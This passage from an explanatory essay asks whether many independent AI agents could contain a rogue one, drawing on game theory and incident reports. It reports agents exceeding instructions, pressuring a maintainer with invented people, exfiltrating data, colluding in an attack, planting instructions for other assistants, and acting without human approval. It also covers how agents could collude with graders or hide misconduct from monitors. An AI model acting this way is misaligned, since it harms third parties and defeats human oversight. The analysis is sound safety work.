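This kind of exclusion has historical precedents. The balance of power in nineteenth-century Europe did little for people too weak to be part of it. The European powers were rivals throughout the century, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part.

In an online exchange, Drexler answered that a general claim about intelligent systems was too weak a reason to dismiss a promising approach. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how they would protect anyone from the stronger systems that followed. Drexler suggested using the weaker systems to plan and build defences before the stronger ones arrived, while the defenders still had far more resources. They therefore disagree partly about whether people would have enough time to do this.

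Other critics expect harm even if AI systems never conspire. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that gain influence and deceive people when it helps. Suppose a bank requires a person to approve every loan, while its rivals let agents decide in seconds. The bank loses customers until it drops the requirement. People lose control this way even if the companies' agents prevent one another from dominating.

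### Matching the rogue system

The balance fails if one system becomes stronger than all the others together, for example by rapidly improving itself. Buterin questioned this possibility in a 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may take over the world. He objected that the leading system in the scenario gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they were. Defenders would have access to improving AI too, though perhaps not to the latest version.

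The defenders' total strength can be misleading if they don't help one another. Suppose a rogue system has a strength of 3 and ten owners have a strength of 1 each. Together, the owners are more than three times as strong, but the rogue system can defeat them one at a time. If it takes over the computers of each owner it defeats, it has a strength of 7 after four victories and the remaining six owners have 6, so the owners have to combine before the fourth defeat to be stronger than it.

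Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. This would help prevent any one system from getting too far ahead.

Hugging Face's defence in July offers mild support for the idea that independent AI systems could hold a rogue one in check. The company analysed the attack with a model that anyone can download, although an unreleased OpenAI model had carried out most of it. Defenders may not need a model as strong as the attacker's if they control the machines and can cut off access. But the attacking agents were trying to do well in a test, and a system trying to keep its access might have been harder to remove.

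### The cost of attack

Equal strength is also not enough where attack takes far fewer resources than defence. In software, the offence–defence balance depends on the task and on how quickly owners install security fixes. LeCun's comparison with the police works best for harm that defenders can interrupt or repair. A defensive AI system can disconnect a hacked server, but it can't recall a dangerous virus that has already infected thousands of people. Buterin's air filters would help in that case, because they work even if nobody has identified the attacker.

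Having more AI systems also means having more that could go rogue. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, and the others contain nine out of ten rogue systems. With 100 systems, the chance that at least one escapes containment is 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). With a single system, which has no others to contain it, the chance is 1%. By this measure alone, 100 systems are safer than one only if they contain more than about 99% of the rogue ones.

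The comparison changes if some failures do more harm than others. A single system that runs everything could do far more damage than one system among 100. Someone who fears a permanent loss of control might reasonably prefer more frequent but smaller failures, provided they don't grow.

### Noticing and acting in time

In July 2026, AI agents exceeded their instructions in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, after switching off the developers' safeguards against hacking and deliberately giving the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people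 to pressure a maintainer into accepting it.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Agents had been able to act for up to three days because staff had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in progress.

People outside AISI also helped to limit the damage. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. Ordinary security software and suspicious people were enough in this case, though Brin may prove right that only AI will eventually be fast enough to catch AI.

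Agents also have to use the warnings they receive. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies how groups of language models fail. In 3,046 recorded runs, a group failed to detect or repair an error, or lost a better answer, after it had a chance to correct itself. Sometimes the agents didn't use a helpful warning or test result, but the total also includes botched repairs and unresolved disagreements, so it doesn't show how many warnings they ignored. These mistakes occurred in ordinary tasks, and agents might pay more attention to an urgent warning about an attack.

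### When two careful agents stop waiting for people

Pressure to act in time can lead agents to stop waiting for human approval. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to correct it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that two agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible together.

In the version with one agent, it can act, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent is unsure what acting is worth, but the person knows and usually makes the better choice. Waiting is therefore useful to an agent that is unsure whether its action would help, but costly to one that is confident and expects the person to make mistakes. If the agent's beliefs about the value of acting follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

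|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β is larger if the person makes more mistakes. If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when it expects acting to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range, it acts without asking, and below it, the agent switches itself off.

A numerical example from Agrawal and colleagues shows how a second agent changes this. Suppose the bank's agent and the hospital's agent are each considering whether to block a supplier. Each expects its own block to be worth 0.4, which is below the limit of 0.5 for acting without approval, so each would wait if it were alone. But if both blocks together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, an agent that expects the other to act will expect its own block to add 0.55, so it will act without asking. Both agents acting without approval is now an equilibrium.

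If the two values simply add up, without the extra 0.15, the pair is corrigible whenever both agents are individually corrigible. Agrawal and colleagues extend this result to larger groups, but show that it can fail if the values depart even slightly from simple addition.

The paper also gives a more intuitive illustration, in which two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act immediately, wait for its government, or switch off, though the table leaves out the third option.

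| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3 each | A 4, B 2 |
| **A waits** | A 2, B 4 | 6 each |

Both do best if both wait. But if A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to act, A does better by acting first, and the same is true for B. Two cautious systems could therefore make a crisis worse because each doubts the other's restraint. Hendrycks similarly worries about competition because a cautious party loses if the others aren't cautious.

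The mathematical results depend on strong assumptions. The main analysis covers two agents that each choose once, at the same time. Their beliefs are fixed, and each knows what the other believes. Everyone, including the person, receives the same payoff, so neither agent has selfish aims. The cable example drops the shared payoff, but Agrawal and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. They didn't test any real AI systems.

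Agrawal and colleagues also define failure broadly. A group fails if there is even one equilibrium in which an agent prefers not to wait, including one in which it switches itself off. The work shows that testing agents separately can't guarantee that they will wait for people as a group, but it doesn't show how often real groups will fail to wait. Agrawal and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for deferring to people and designing tasks so that the value of the agents' combined actions is close to the sum of the actions' separate values.

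### Independent failures

A hundred defenders that make the same mistakes provide much less protection than a hundred that err independently. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many independent agents a group is worth with the formula N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ measures how correlated their errors are. If ρ is 0.2, 100 agents are worth about five independent ones, and adding more hardly helps.

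The balance of power would be in greater danger if many systems went rogue together, because potential defenders would become attackers. Anderson thinks AI developers and outside evaluators underestimate this risk. The agents in July seem to have become dangerous in a particular situation, and when some did, others followed. Many accounts of dangerous AI instead describe a system that secretly pursues the same harmful goal wherever it is.

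Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Harmful ideas could spread from one agent to another, or many agents could encounter the same trigger in a place they all use, such as a popular website or a company's code repository. He cites experiments in which agent-to-agent spread was easy to prevent, but suggests that researchers may find it hard to simulate the ideas that would spread in practice.

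AISI's tests give some evidence that different developers' models don't all fail together. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

However, the runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left, so one agent's misconduct made further misconduct easier. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going beyond the task. These accidents may explain part of the difference between the models.

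### Defending, joining or standing aside

Even strong defenders with independent weaknesses won't contain a rogue system if they would rather join or ignore it. Of the 1,200 or so OpenAI agents that used the message board in July, about 500 didn't join the attack on Hugging Face. But as of 26 August, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had reported the group or tried to stop it. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of doing either, the chance that none would do so would have been less than one in 100,000.

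Anderson is cautious about what this shows, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat and so were less likely than others to report cheating. OpenAI had also made the models more likely to help with hacking for this test. Copies of one model don't make independent decisions, and an agent in an isolated test may have nowhere to send a report. The lack of public evidence also doesn't prove that no agent objected.

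The evidence of why agents joined is clearer. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already taking part. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent contributed, because it taught them to defer to other agents.

Agents in AISI's tests also helped one another without permission. One posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents followed. AISI's summary mentions no agent that reported another. The same activity included attempts to plant instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and obey them. A rogue agent may therefore be able to hijack a defender without persuading it to change sides.

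In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, copies of a model sabotaged one another's work because the others were interfering with their own tasks. That kind of rivalry wouldn't provide the accountability Brin wants. An agent that responds only to obstacles to its own task might ignore a rogue system that was harming somebody else, or help it if their tasks coincided.

### Agents with different developers and owners

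Most of this evidence comes from agents that ran the same model and had the same owner. Each could partly predict the others from its own inclinations, so an agent that was tempted to join had some reason to think the others were too, even before they exchanged a message.

The July group also met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Its members were similar, communicated freely, made repeated attempts and could continue when hundreds of agents did not take part. Only their large number should have made collusion harder. Agents from different developers would have less in common, and those with opposing tasks would have less reason to trust one another.

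Different owners also give agents different jobs. Hugging Face's AI systems helped staff detect and investigate the attack because the company had deployed them for that purpose. They weren't members of the attacking group, and nobody had asked them to share its goal. LeCun's argument depends on outsiders like these, which can defend against a rogue group even if none of its members report it. The events in July therefore support his argument better than Brin's, although people directed much of the defence.

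Agents from different developers could still collude. Language models can all read an invitation to collude written in English, and agents in earlier experiments matched prices without a private channel. Developers may also train their agents in similar ways. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains agents to work under a coordinator, as OpenAI does, though this is unconfirmed.

Separate ownership can also make agents less likely to intervene. A hospital's agent may see only a small part of an attack on a bank, and the hospital may not want it to spend time investigating. Even if the agent recognises the attack, the hospital's lawyers may prefer to say nothing.

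An experiment could help separate these effects by inviting agents to join a harmful plan. The organisers would vary whether the invitation came from a copy of the invited agent or from another developer's agent, and whether the two agents had the same owner. They would also need to give every agent a working way to report the plan, and count how many joined, reported it or did neither.

### Making defection more likely

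Suppose 20 agents take part in a plan that will fail if any of them reports it. Each agent values its share of the gains at 100. If an agent thinks each of the other 19 is 99% likely to stay silent, then by its estimate the plan has an 83% chance of success (0.99¹⁹), so a reward for reporting has to be worth more than 83. If it thinks each is only 80% likely to stay silent, the chance falls to 1.4%, and a reward of 2 is enough. Doubting the others makes reporting more attractive to each agent, which gives all of them more reason to doubt each other.

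Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently capable systems could remove the doubt by predicting one another accurately. They might also value the gains so highly that people couldn't offer a large enough reward. This objection is stronger for future systems than for today's, since nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do. Copies of one model need less proof of how the others will behave, so owners who want agents to check one another should mix models from different families and restrict private communication between them.

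Owners could also create doubt by sending their agents fake invitations to misbehave. If nine in ten invitations were fake, an agent that accepted one would have at most a 10% chance of joining a real plan, even if it trusted its partners completely. This works only if agents can't tell fake invitations from real ones, and more capable agents may get better at doing so.

An agent has to value a reward for informing and believe that it will receive it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law scholar and a philosopher, propose letting AI systems make contracts and own property to reduce conflict with humans. These rights might also make rewards for informers more credible, because an agent's owner couldn't simply withdraw the reward. But it isn't clear that today's agents want property, and a rogue agent could use the same rights to pay for computers or help.

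Paying for accusations also encourages false ones. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is rogue, and an informer correctly reports 90% of rogue agents but wrongly accuses 1% of the others. Only about one accusation in 12 will be correct. Owners should therefore pay only after independent investigators confirm a report, and suspects need a chance to respond, because a rogue agent could accuse the defenders first.

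Reports also have to reach someone who will act on them, through a channel that the accused agents can't read or block. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the 27 June alert, and a report from one of the agents might not have stopped it either.

Training agents to report misconduct has risks. Anderson warns that adding another language model to grade their behaviour won't be enough if misconduct still helps them score well. The agents may learn to hide it better or collude with the grader. Training them to resist hostile agents can also go wrong. In a simulated business contest, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to this kind of training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left the training out of a later model.

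For these reasons, owners shouldn't rely mainly on an agent's willingness to betray its partners. They can assign reporting to a separate monitor that runs a different developer's model, gains nothing from the group's success and has no other task. Anderson also recommends using different models as monitors. A separate monitor may still miss an attack or read a planted instruction, but it can raise the alarm without giving up its own goal.
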